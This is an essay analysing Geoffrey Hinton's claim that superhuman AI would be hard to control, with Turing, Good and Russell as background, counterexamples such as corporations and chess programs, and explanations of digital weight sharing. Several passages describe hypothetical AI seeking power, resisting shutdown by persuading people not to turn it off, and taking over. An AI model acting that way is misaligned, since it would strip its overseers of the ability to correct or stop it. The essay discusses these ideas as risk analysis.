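# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that humans have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves, and what it shows about superintelligence

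## What exactly does Hinton claim?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has warned of a serious risk that people will lose control of AI. He argues that AI will become more intelligent than people, that people have never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves, and that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He has made this argument in many interviews with slightly different wording, and some versions claim much more than others.

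A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of adjustable connections, loosely based on the brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Programmers write a learning procedure that sets the weights as the network works through its training data, and the weights store what the network learns. For years most AI researchers told Hinton that nothing complicated would come of this, as he recalls in University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024). In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in pictures. Google bought the company he founded on this work, and he stayed at Google for ten years, according to Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. He left in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google's business.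 In October 2024 he and John Hopfield of Princeton University won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their early work on neural networks.

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Hinton uses the word "superintelligence", but more often he says "smarter than us" or "more intelligent than ourselves", and he uses all three interchangeably. They are not quite equivalent, because an AI could be smarter than most people, or smarter than anyone in some respects, and still fall short of superintelligence. How hard an AI would be to control presumably depends on how much smarter than us it is.

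### How he has put it since 2023

Hinton came to the argument late. In November 2026 he admitted to an audience in Toronto that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing, according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). He had also assumed that such networks were decades off, he told the New York Times in 2023 (quoted in Popular Science, *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*). Then he "suddenly switched" his views, as he told MIT Technology Review in the week he left Google (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). He now thought that AI was close to human intelligence and would go well past it. He had also come to see digital networks as a very different kind of intelligence, since identical copies can each learn something new and share it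 immediately. So the change was mainly in his forecast, as he had previously thought that the question of whether people could control a smarter machine could wait.

Hinton made the control claim from the start. On 2 May 2023, the day after the news of his resignation, he told Jake Tapper of CNN that he knew of hardly any case of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". In CNN's report, carried by the news site KTVZ, this is one of several reasons he gives why restrictions on a much smarter AI would fail. He also says that the AI would have learned manipulation from people and would know how to program its way round the restrictions. He was more tentative on the radio programme The World the same day, when, according to Deseret News, he said it was "not clear" that people could control such a system.

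On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in October 2023, Hinton stressed novelty, saying that "for the first time ever we may have things more intelligent than us" (CBS News, 2023). That month CBS News also reported him making a stronger claim than almost any he has made since on this point. He said that people normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally novel, and that they must not get it wrong with AI.

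A year later, on 8 October 2024, the day his Nobel Prize was announced, Hinton told the Washington Post that people have "no experience with what it's like to have things smarter than us", as quoted by Popular Science. He also compared AI with climate change in a telephone interview with Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize's website, published there as *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said everybody knows what to do about the climate, which is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing, but he had no comparable solution for AI.

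The fullest version is in an interview Hinton gave in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, which the same website publishes as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). It contains both claims. Hinton says nobody knows what will happen once people have created beings more intelligent than themselves, because "we've never been in that situation before". He then adds that, on the whole, less intelligent things don't control more intelligent ones, and that the only good exception he can think of is a baby controlling its mother. Four days later, in his speech at the Nobel banquet, he said that people have "no idea whether we can stay in control" (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*).

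Later that month he made the argument in two sentences on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. The first, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, was "We've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before". In the second, he asked how many examples the listener knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

His most recent wording comes from the Hinton Lectures of 9–11 November 2026, a public series he hosts in Toronto (programme in AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Field reports him as saying that "in nature" a system seldom controls others more intelligent than itself. The phrase "in nature" excludes companies, armies and governments. He also said the main problem is that a system can be intelligent without "wanting what we want".

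### Built, dealt with, controlled

In these statements, Hinton says that people have never been in this situation, have never had to deal with things smarter than themselves, or have no experience of them. The saying that humanity has never built anything smarter than itself is therefore a paraphrase. Hinton does talk about creating such things, but mostly about what AI researchers are doing now and what will come of it.

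Hinton usually claims that people have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves. This is a bolder claim about history than saying that they have never built such a thing, because anything more intelligent that people have ever faced would refute it, whoever or whatever made it. The claim about building could be refuted only by a past human invention more intelligent than its makers. From here on, "the novelty claim" means that people have never built or dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves.

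The control claim, by contrast, is a generalisation over many pairs of things, nearly all of which have nothing to do with AI, and it allows exceptions. Hinton himself offers one, a baby's control of its mother. A single counterexample can't refute the claim, though enough of them would weaken it. Hinton used a stricter form in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes. He asked for examples of a *much* smarter thing under the control of a much less smart one, and Kantrowitz answered "Zero". The word "much" excludes the mother and baby, since Hinton says they don't differ much in intelligence. The stricter form has fewer exceptions, but it applies only to an AI that is much smarter than people, not to one that is slightly smarter.

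There is some tension between the two claims. If people have never faced a superior intelligence, no human experience of that situation can support the control claim, so its cases must come from animals or infants. The more unusual AI is, the less obvious it is that those cases apply to it. Hinton tends to make the two claims together, as he did on Today, so it is easy to mistake them for one.

### The argument in steps

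Hinton has not set the argument out formally in any of these statements. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. People have no experience of dealing with anything more intelligent than themselves.
3. Less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones.
4. AI systems more intelligent than people will have reasons to seek control.
5. So there is a serious risk that people will lose control of AI.

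The argument depends on premise 1, and Hinton is more confident of it than of the rest. In the Nobel interview he says that leading researchers disagree about when AI will become smarter than humans, but almost all agree that it will, unless "we blow ourselves up" first. His own guess at the time was even odds within about 20 years.

Given premise 1, the conclusion depends on both premise 3 and premise 4. If the control claim is true but smarter machines have no reason to seek control, people would live alongside something they could not command, which might be uncomfortable or might be no worse than living with the weather. If the machines do seek control but the control claim is false, people would have to fight them and might well win. Only if both premises hold would there be an attempt at takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control that people cannot reverse) and a reason to expect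 it to succeed.

Premise 2, the novelty claim, gives the argument much less support. It removes one source of comfort, the thought that people have always managed before, but the lack of precedent doesn't support pessimism either. Someone who accepted only premises 1 and 2 could conclude only that we don't know what will happen. Getting from novelty to danger requires a further premise like the one Hinton gave on 60 Minutes, that people usually get new things wrong at the first attempt and that here there may be no second. He doesn't repeat that premise in the later statements.

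Hinton says least about the fourth premise. He gives no reason why a smarter machine would want control in either the short version on Today or the long answer in Stockholm. He had offered one in 2023. Taylor reports his worry that robots free to choose their own subgoals might arrive at "I need to get more power". A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Hinton called this a nightmare scenario and imagined a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin granting the robots that freedom. The November 2026 remark about intelligence and wanting what we want is more general but weaker. It gives a reason to think that an AI's aims might differ from ours, but it doesn't show that those aims would include control over us.

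Hinton does answer one objection, which is that humans make AI systems and so can build them to stay under control. Gorillas did not design humans, but engineers do design AI. In the Nobel interview, Hinton replies that people write the program that tells a neural network how to learn, but the finished system draws its structure from data, and nobody programmed that structure. Its makers are left to shape it through reward, punishment and, above all, the example they set in the training data. This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a maker's control is automatic. It leaves open how far good training could go, though Hinton plainly thinks training matters, since he objects in the same answer to training chatbots on the diaries of serial killers.

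Hinton's conclusion is about risk, and he rejects certainty in either direction. In Stockholm he said that anyone who says it is all going to be fine is "crazy", and so is anyone who says that AI will inevitably take over. In a later CBS interview he put the chance of takeover at very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, adding, as Fortune reports, that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. The range is wide enough for experts to agree on easily, but it still rules out ignoring the problem, which seems to be its purpose. On Today he was more definite, giving a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades.

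Hinton's practical advice depends on only part of his argument. In Stockholm he called for a great deal of basic research on whether people can stay in control, "because we really don't know". Premises 1 and 2 are enough to justify that research. Someone who doubts the control claim, or who sees no reason why machines would seek power, could still want it done. His alarm, and figures like 10 to 20%, also need premises 3 and 4.

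### Turing, Good and Russell

Hinton credits the argument to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. He says Turing had about one sentence in the early 1950s to the effect that "we're finished" once machines are smarter than us, though he admits that Turing did not put it like that. Turing's actual wording was milder, and he made the point twice.

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, quoted in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has banned machinery for fear of this. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) said that a thinking machine might turn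 out to be cleverer than people, and asked where that would leave us. He thought people would find this deeply humbling even if they stayed in charge, say by cutting the power whenever it mattered. He expected the danger within the next thousand years, if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

In the same talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing anticipated Hinton's point about systems that nobody programmed. He said that one need not understand how a machine's orders lead to its behaviour, just as one need not understand germination to plant a seed. He also guessed that programming a machine to think would be a lot like teaching.

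In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. This is close to what superintelligence means now. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. People would then not need to invent anything else, but only if the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Russell observes that people who cite the passage usually leave out this condition, but Hinton's worry is entirely about it. Good also concedes that people would depend on the machine's help to control it, as the control claim would lead one to expect. When Hinton asked at the Nobel banquet for research on how to stop the new beings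 "from wanting to take control", he was asking how to make them docile in Good's sense.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known illustration four years before Hinton took it up. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. Russell's "gorilla problem", which is the control claim as seen by the weaker party, is whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

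But Russell treats it as a problem to solve and does not think the comparison proves much by itself. He writes that it is logically possible that such machines could take over the world, and that if we knew nothing more, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research. He recoils from that, as he says most AI researchers do, so he looks for the reason why better AI might be a bad thing. He finds it in the objectives that people give to machines. People are bad at stating what they want, a capable machine will pursue what they stated, and almost any objective gives it a reason to keep itself running. This is premise 4, worked out in far more detail than in any of Hinton's interviews. The argument also undermines Turing's safeguard of turning off the power, because a machine that has to fetch the coffee cannot do so once it is off.

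## Has humanity never built anything smarter than itself?

Hinton often compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. At the press conference on his Nobel Prize, he said that machines overtook people in physical strength and that AI will overtake them "in intellectual ability", according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). In a podcast interview the following June, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that nobody can make a living digging ditches any more because a machine digs them much better, and that he thinks routine intellectual work is going the same way. Hinton's *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), an essay for Time magazine, adds that the AI revolution is happening much faster.

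The history supports part of Hinton's case. People once depended on their own strength, yet they built machines far stronger than themselves. That makes it harder to dismiss as absurd the idea that they could build something smarter. The history also shows how quickly a human ability can lose its market value once machines are better at it.

But it gives no reason to fear for human control. People have lived for two centuries with machines that could crush them, and they still decide what the machines do, presumably because they are smarter than the machines. A digger supplies the force, but a person chooses where to dig. This history is therefore a poor guide to machines that are smarter than people. Hinton seems to see this. Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024) reports that at a dinner in Toronto in October 2024 he likened the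 coming job losses to those of the Industrial Revolution, but also said that it is very hard to model AI's future on other things, because "the internet wasn't producing beings more intelligent than us". He uses the comparison to forecast job losses and leaves the question of control open.

A sceptic can also use the comparison against Hinton. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published on The Technium before ChatGPT, Kevin Kelly points out that machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. If intellect follows the same course, we should expect many specialised programs and no superintelligence. Hinton has to answer that a neural network is much less specialised than a digger. On the podcast he said that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, knew thousands of times more than any one person,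 and more in almost every area. That is a good answer, but it depends on how AI differs from the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

### Calculators, chess and Go

People have already built many things that outperform them at some intellectual task. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, and Hinton says people will never again match the best programs at chess or Go. If "smarter than us" meant better than us at one such task, the claim that humans have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves would have been false for decades.

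People can easily control chess programs because the programs can only play chess. According to a comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, when a modern program makes a move that looks odd, even a grandmaster should conclude that it is better than the move he expected. He cannot beat the program by playing well, but he can close the laptop, and the program cannot stop him. So chess programs are a reassuring precedent only for systems that people can control from outside the area where the system is better, and a system that can do more leaves people fewer ways to do that.

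Hinton's defenders can reply that he never meant superiority at a single skill, and that no calculator or chess program is close to superintelligence. This reply preserves his claim that humans have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves, but it makes chess and Go weak evidence for what comes next, because a chess program's superiority has never spread to anything else. Hinton used both games as such evidence at a conference in New York in May 2026, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His other example, mathematics, is much better evidence because research mathematics takes more than one narrow skill.

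### Does "smarter than us" mean anything?

David Krakauer, a professor of complex systems who heads the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the whole comparison is confused. He replied to Hinton in June 2023, in an interview with the writer Ian Leslie, *FLASHPOINTS #12* (Leslie, 2023). Leslie had summarised Hinton as saying that people had already created something vastly more intelligent than any human. Hinton was predicting this, so part of Krakauer's reply criticises a claim Hinton had not made. But his main objection applies to the prediction too.

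Krakauer argues that calling an AI more intelligent than a person is a category error, like calling a car a faster runner than you. A Formula One car is faster on an even surface, but it can't climb a flight of stairs. Intelligence likewise has many components. No one says that a calculator is better at mathematics than the mathematician Henri Poincaré, though it multiplies faster. Krakauer also complains that Hinton has not defined his terms, which is true of most of Hinton's interviews.

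Krakauer also defines intelligence as "doing the most with the least". Newton's laws, for example, fit on one page and replace long catalogues of the planets' daily positions. He says a language model is more like a giant library. At school, he and his friends called people smart if they could work things out without having read the answers. He adds that the first IQ tests asked for facts, and that testers later switched to abstract puzzles when they realised they were measuring knowledge. He thinks anyone impressed by how much knowledge a language model contains is making the same mistake of treating knowledge as intelligence.

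Kelly goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because there is no single scale for it. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

Krakauer's account of intelligence is appealing as an account of good science, but it does little to weaken Hinton's argument. The library comparison is less convincing now. On the day of Hinton's New York talk, Lichtenberg reports, an AI proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it, and no library held that proof. More importantly, a machine's inefficiency doesn't protect the people it outperforms. A machine that had to read a million books before it could out-argue every politician alive would still out-argue them. Krakauer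 may be right that such a machine doesn't deserve to be called "intelligent", but Hinton could concede this and his argument would still stand.

The same goes for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection after the New York talk that researchers are creating interactive fiction and not "beings", since a model that talks like a person need not have any inner states. Whether an AI has inner states matters a great deal to whether anyone could wrong it, but much less to whether it could beat us at something. Chess programs beat human players whether or not they have inner states.

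The racing car is a better objection because it shows that superiority depends on the task. The comparison is still meaningful, since the car is faster than a runner on a road. Hinton's argument needs machines to be superior only at tasks that would help them compete with people for influence and control, such as planning, persuasion, science and engineering. They could still be bad at climbing stairs or judging a Beatles song. In his Time essay, Hinton expects AI to become much smarter than people at almost everything, including persuasion, and says that we won't be able to turn it off because it will talk us out of it.

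This also answers Kelly. Two minds are hard to rank when each is better than the other at something that matters. But if one is better at every task on the list, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks, so we don't need a single scale. Kelly's squirrel is better than we are at remembering acorns, but we would clearly win a dispute with it over the wood.

The reply has limits. An AI that was far better than people at science but much worse at planning would be neither smarter nor less smart than us in the relevant sense, and we couldn't use Hinton's argument to predict what to expect from it. Being good at these tasks is also not the same as having influence. Kelly notes that no amount of thinking about the existing literature will reveal how a cell ages, because somebody has to run the experiments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument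 that there are many forms of power, and that greater competence may not outweigh the others. So "smarter than us" can have a clear enough meaning for the novelty claim, but the control claim needs further support.

### Firms, states, markets and science

Another problem with defining "smarter" by planning, persuasion, science and engineering is that organisations do these things better than individuals, and people have been building organisations for thousands of years.

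In a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British act let anyone register a company for a fee. He argued that every corporation, whatever its business, has revenue as one of its goals, because one that earns nothing goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. A corporation can also replace any of the people in it, including the chief executive. Stross sees little sign of human-like AI arriving soon, and thinks corporations are the artificial minds we should be studying. Kuipers (2012) had similarly rated the risk of a robot takeover as very small and pointed out that we already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations.

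In the experiments that AI Impacts collects, groups mostly do better than individuals, but by modest margins. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, perhaps partly because members caught one another's mistakes. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments tested small teams on puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how much smarter a large organisation like Walmart is than a person.

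The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Corporations come closest to the collective form, though according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom reserves that name for systems much more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

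Organisations are also slow. In the reading guide's example, someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. Any cleverness Target has as a company went into its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

Corporations also aren't reliably clever. According to the comment about chess programs, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that outsiders had known for some time that it was making a mistake. The stock market's mistakes are harder for outsiders to spot, and hardly anyone believes a stranger who claims to predict large price changes from public information. But nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear reactor, so the market, like the chess programs, is superhuman at one task.

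I think the scientific community is too broad to be treated that way. It is far better at science than any scientist, and it supplies most of what engineers know. But it has no agenda and doesn't plan or bargain as a single body, so there is hardly an agent that anyone could lose control to. States have both agendas and armies, and they are probably the best counterexample among human creations to the claim that humans have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves.

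A defender of Hinton's argument could say that "us" means humanity as a whole. No firm or state can be smarter than humanity as a whole, because it is part of humanity. This defence works, but AI would then also have to be smarter than humanity as a whole to count, and Hinton's forecasts seem to be about AI that beats individuals. According to Global News, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, drew this distinction in 2024 when he shared a stage with Hinton in Toronto. He said that AI was already smarter than some people at specific things but not smarter than humans collectively. A defender has to use the same comparison for AI as for firms and states.

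The better defence is that organisations consist of people. Every decision a company makes passes through someone who can understand it, object to it, leak it or resign. An organisation also can't think much faster or more deeply than its members allow. This leaves open how well people control firms and states, but it at least explains why their existence has not settled the question about AI. An explanation is needed because, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out, the argument that highly competent agents with bad goals will end up in charge appears to apply to corporations too.

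### Pupils and children

Nearly everyone, including Hinton, has dealt with somebody smarter than themselves. In the Stockholm interview, he recalls a school friend "who was always much cleverer than me" and who got him interested in how the brain stores memories (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). Parents often raise children who outdo them, and good teachers hope their pupils will too.

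In some ways a gifted child is a closer match for AI than a corporation is. The child may be smarter than its parents in general, not just at one task. Its parents made it without designing its mind, and they had to rely on reward, punishment and example, the same controls Hinton says people have over a neural network. Parents eventually lose control of the child, usually without regret.

A child can be smarter than its parents without being smarter than humanity as a whole. Einstein's parents might have been unable to check his work, but other physicists could. The gap between child and parents is also small compared with the one Hinton fears, and the child grows up among people, with human needs and roughly human loyalties. Still, the example shows that Hinton's remark about having "no experience" of things smarter than us is true only of the species, because individuals have plenty of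 experience with people smarter than themselves.

### What is left of the claim

Hinton's claim survives in its narrowest form, which is that people have never built or dealt with a single system, not itself made up of people, that outperforms the best humans at most of the tasks that bring influence. This is much less striking than the claim that we have never built anything smarter than ourselves. It may also look suspiciously convenient, since each qualification is there to exclude a counterexample.

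I think the qualifications are fair, because each one removes something that helped people live with the earlier cases. A chess player can leave the game, a company's employees can refuse to go along with it, and other gifted people can check a gifted child's work. People could not count on any of this with a superintelligence. They have long dealt with things that are smarter than they are in one respect, collectively, or by a little, but never with something that is much smarter in most of the ways that matter and isn't made up of people.

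## Why does Hinton expect machines to surpass human intelligence?

Hinton came to expect machines smarter than humans through a project that failed. In his last couple of years at Google, he tried to find a way to run large language models on about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of roughly a megawatt. He told Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, in the podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton* that he never made it work, but that the attempt taught him to appreciate digital computers. At an MIT panel in October 2023, transcribed by CBMM (2023), he said he had had an epiphany that spring. For 50 years he had thought that AI would work a bit better if researchers made it a bit more like the brain. He now suspected that digital networks were "just a better form of intelligence", which could not have evolved because it uses so much energy.

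Hinton has lectured on this ever since. The abstract of his May 2023 lecture, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contains most of the argument, and the University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) gives a fuller version. Both start from a difference in hardware and conclude that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

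### Mortal computation

A digital computer treats every signal as a 0 or a 1, so small differences between two chips don't affect the result. This takes a lot of power and very precise manufacturing, but it means anyone can copy a network's weights to another machine and get exactly the same network. Hinton calls such a network immortal because it can outlast the machine it runs on, as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

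The alternative he explored at Google is analog computation, in which a physical quantity such as a voltage directly represents a number. It needs far less power because the components don't have to be exact. But no two components are quite alike, so the learning procedure has to fit the weights to the quirks of one device, and those weights would be wrong on any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation because what the device has learned dies with it. He thinks brains work this way, and told Hellermark that "the weights in my brain are no good for any other brain".

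This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because engineers routinely move networks between machines and nobody can copy one person's connections into another person's head. A digital network's weights will run on any suitable machine, but they fit only the design they were trained in. A company that designs a network with a different arrangement of connections can't simply copy the old weights into it.

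Since brains can't exchange weights, people have to pass on knowledge through what they say and do. In Hinton's account, a speaker produces a sentence and the listener works out how to change their own weights so that they would have said the same thing. AI researchers call this distillation when they train a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs. It works better for networks than for people, because a language model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "she put the kettle on the", a teacher network might give "stove" 60%, "hob" 25% and "giraffe" almost nothing, and the student can learn from all of these numbers, whereas a human pupil hears only "stove". Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton as saying in May 2023 that getting someone else to understand quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process".

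### Weight averaging

Identical digital copies have a quicker way. Start *N* copies with the same weights and give each one different data. Each copy works out how it would like to change its weights to absorb what it has seen. Then every copy makes the average of all those changes:

new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change *N*) / *N*

Suppose three copies of a model each have a certain weight set to 0.50. One copy computes a change of +0.06, another computes -0.03, and the third computes no change. The average is +0.01, so all three set the weight to 0.51. Hinton calls this averaging "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The copies average their changes to every other weight too, which leaves them identical again and ready for the next round.

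A small change worked out from one batch of text reduces the network's errors on that batch. The average of the changes from a thousand batches is the same change that a single network would make in one step on all thousand together, so each copy ends up roughly as if it had read everything. A single network could learn about as much by reading it all in turn, but it would take far longer. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta's language model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three words a second, day and night, a person would need more than 100,000 years to hear that much.

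Hinton often compares the copies to 10,000 people where "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Averaging the copies' weight changes doesn't quite do this. It works very well for pooling lessons that many copies keep encountering, but much less well for spreading a single copy's discovery. If one copy's update raises a weight by 0.05 and the other 9,999 leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.000005. The lesson almost disappears unless it comes up again in later rounds or the engineers scale up the change.

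### 25,000 years of talking

Suppose a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question, and a teacher says one sentence every five seconds. The teacher then passes on 20 bits a second. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Reading them out at 20 bits a second would take 8 × 10^11 seconds, or about 25,000 years without a break. Hinton's figure for one exchange between copies is lower, "of the order of a trillion bits", but even that would take the teacher about 1,600 years.

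A connection of one gigabit a second, which is slow for a data centre, could carry all 1.6 × 10^13 bits in about four and a half hours. That is 50 million times as fast as the teacher, which supports Hinton's claim that digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He makes the claim in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025.

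But this compares how much two channels can carry, which isn't the same as how much useful knowledge they convey. A pupil who already understands English, numbers and how objects behave needs only what is new, and a short sentence can often supply it. "The bridge is down" contains very few bits but could save your life. Most of the bits in a network's weights mean nothing on their own, and many weights could shift a little without changing any of the network's answers. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compressed the data that copies of their model sent one another during training and found that training suffered very little.

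Chatbots also learned most of what they know from sentences people wrote, so language can evidently carry an enormous amount of knowledge. The chatbots' advantage is that many copies can read at once.

### How far averaging stretches

In ordinary training, the copies average their changes after every step, so they need very fast links. In a newer method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each copy takes many steps alone before they all average. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that this cuts communication by a factor of up to 500 and that the results match ordinary training with up to eight copies. Qi and colleagues used a related method to train a network of 107 billion weights over links of one gigabit per second. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the copies can learn from quite different kinds of data without doing worse,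 and the method works better as models get larger.

All this supports Hinton, whose argument depends on copies that can learn different things separately and then share them. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the more steps the copies take alone, the further their weights drift apart and the worse the average becomes, which limits how long they can train separately. *NoLoCo* (2025) tested a version in which copies average only within small groups, and the training procedure had to be changed to stop the weights from diverging. Eight copies are also far fewer than the thousands in Hinton's lectures, although ordinary training, which averages constantly, already uses many more than eight.

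Unrelated networks can't share knowledge this way. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights will usually store the same knowledge in different places. A connection that helps one network recognise dogs might help the other with French verbs, and the average of the two would be no use for either. So a chatbot from OpenAI and a chatbot from Google have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do. In his abstracts, Hinton specifies copies of exactly the same model, but he is less careful when he says that digital intelligence as such is better at sharing. The copies also have to be learning, because a chatbot with fixed weights has no changes to pool, however many people it talks to.

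### Does backpropagation beat the brain?

Hinton also suspects that digital networks have a better way of learning than brains do. They use backpropagation, which he and other researchers introduced in the 1980s, to work out how each weight contributed to an error.

A network with two weights is enough to show how backpropagation works. The input is 1. The first weight multiplies it by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the output is 6. The right answer is 5, and the error is the square of the gap, which is 1. The chain rule of calculus, applied backwards from the output, shows how fast the error would grow with a slight increase in each weight. The rate is 6 for the first weight and 4 for the second, so the procedure lowers both weights in proportion to these rates. If it multiplies the rates by 0.01, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, and the output falls to about 5.74. After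 enough repetitions, the output gets very close to 5.

These rates are called gradients. In a network with a trillion weights, one backward pass computes all trillion gradients, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Without backpropagation, a programmer might have to change the weights one at a time and see what each change did.

Hinton told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in an interview carried by The Singju Post, that we don't know how the brain determines whether to strengthen or weaken a connection. He told Hellermark that it must be getting gradients somehow, and that whether it uses some approximate form of backpropagation is "a big open question". In October 2024 he told Brindle, in *Geoffrey Hinton on his Nobel Prize*, that it probably doesn't.

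This makes it difficult to claim that backpropagation is better. In the Toronto abstract, Hinton writes that it scales much better than "any procedure yet found for analog hardware". That is true, but it compares backpropagation only with procedures that engineers have invented. The brain is also analog hardware, and nobody has found the procedure it runs, which might be much better.

Hinton said on 60 Minutes in 2023 that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do" (CBS News). He took this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections than the brain does.

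It might, but the count of connections is weak evidence. Much of a brain's wiring supports abilities that a quiz of facts wouldn't test, such as staying upright or recognising your sister from behind. One connection in a brain also may not do the same amount of work as one weight in a computer.

Hinton's own figures support a different explanation. In an interview with AIhub, he treated each fixation of the eyes as one training example and assumed 10 billion of them in a lifetime, which gives a brain about 10,000 connections per example. A chatbot with a trillion connections that trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 15 tokens per connection. We should expect the chatbot to pack its knowledge more tightly even if its learning procedure is no better, because it has much more data to fit into far fewer connections.

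### Children need far fewer words

People do much better than machines if we count words and not connections. A child has met somewhere between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13, according to an estimate in *Once Upon a Time* (2025). Llama 3 met at least 15,000 times as many tokens, and 150,000 times as many if the lower figure is right. (*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* puts the usual gap at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures for Llama 3 come to about five.)

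The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to close this gap. In the 2026 round, entrants to the two standard tracks must train a language model on fewer than 100 million or fewer than 10 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They may go through the text only ten times, but they can use as much computing power as they like (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising gains in earlier rounds came from changing the design of the networks and what they were trained to do. That suggests part of the gap comes from how engineers build these models. Until recently, they had little reason to economise on text.

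Hinton answered this objection at the MIT panel. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a great deal, with a network that starts from nothing. The difference is much smaller if you give the undergraduate and a trained language model a new task and a few examples. Both start with what statisticians call a rich prior, meaning many useful expectations about what the answer will look like.

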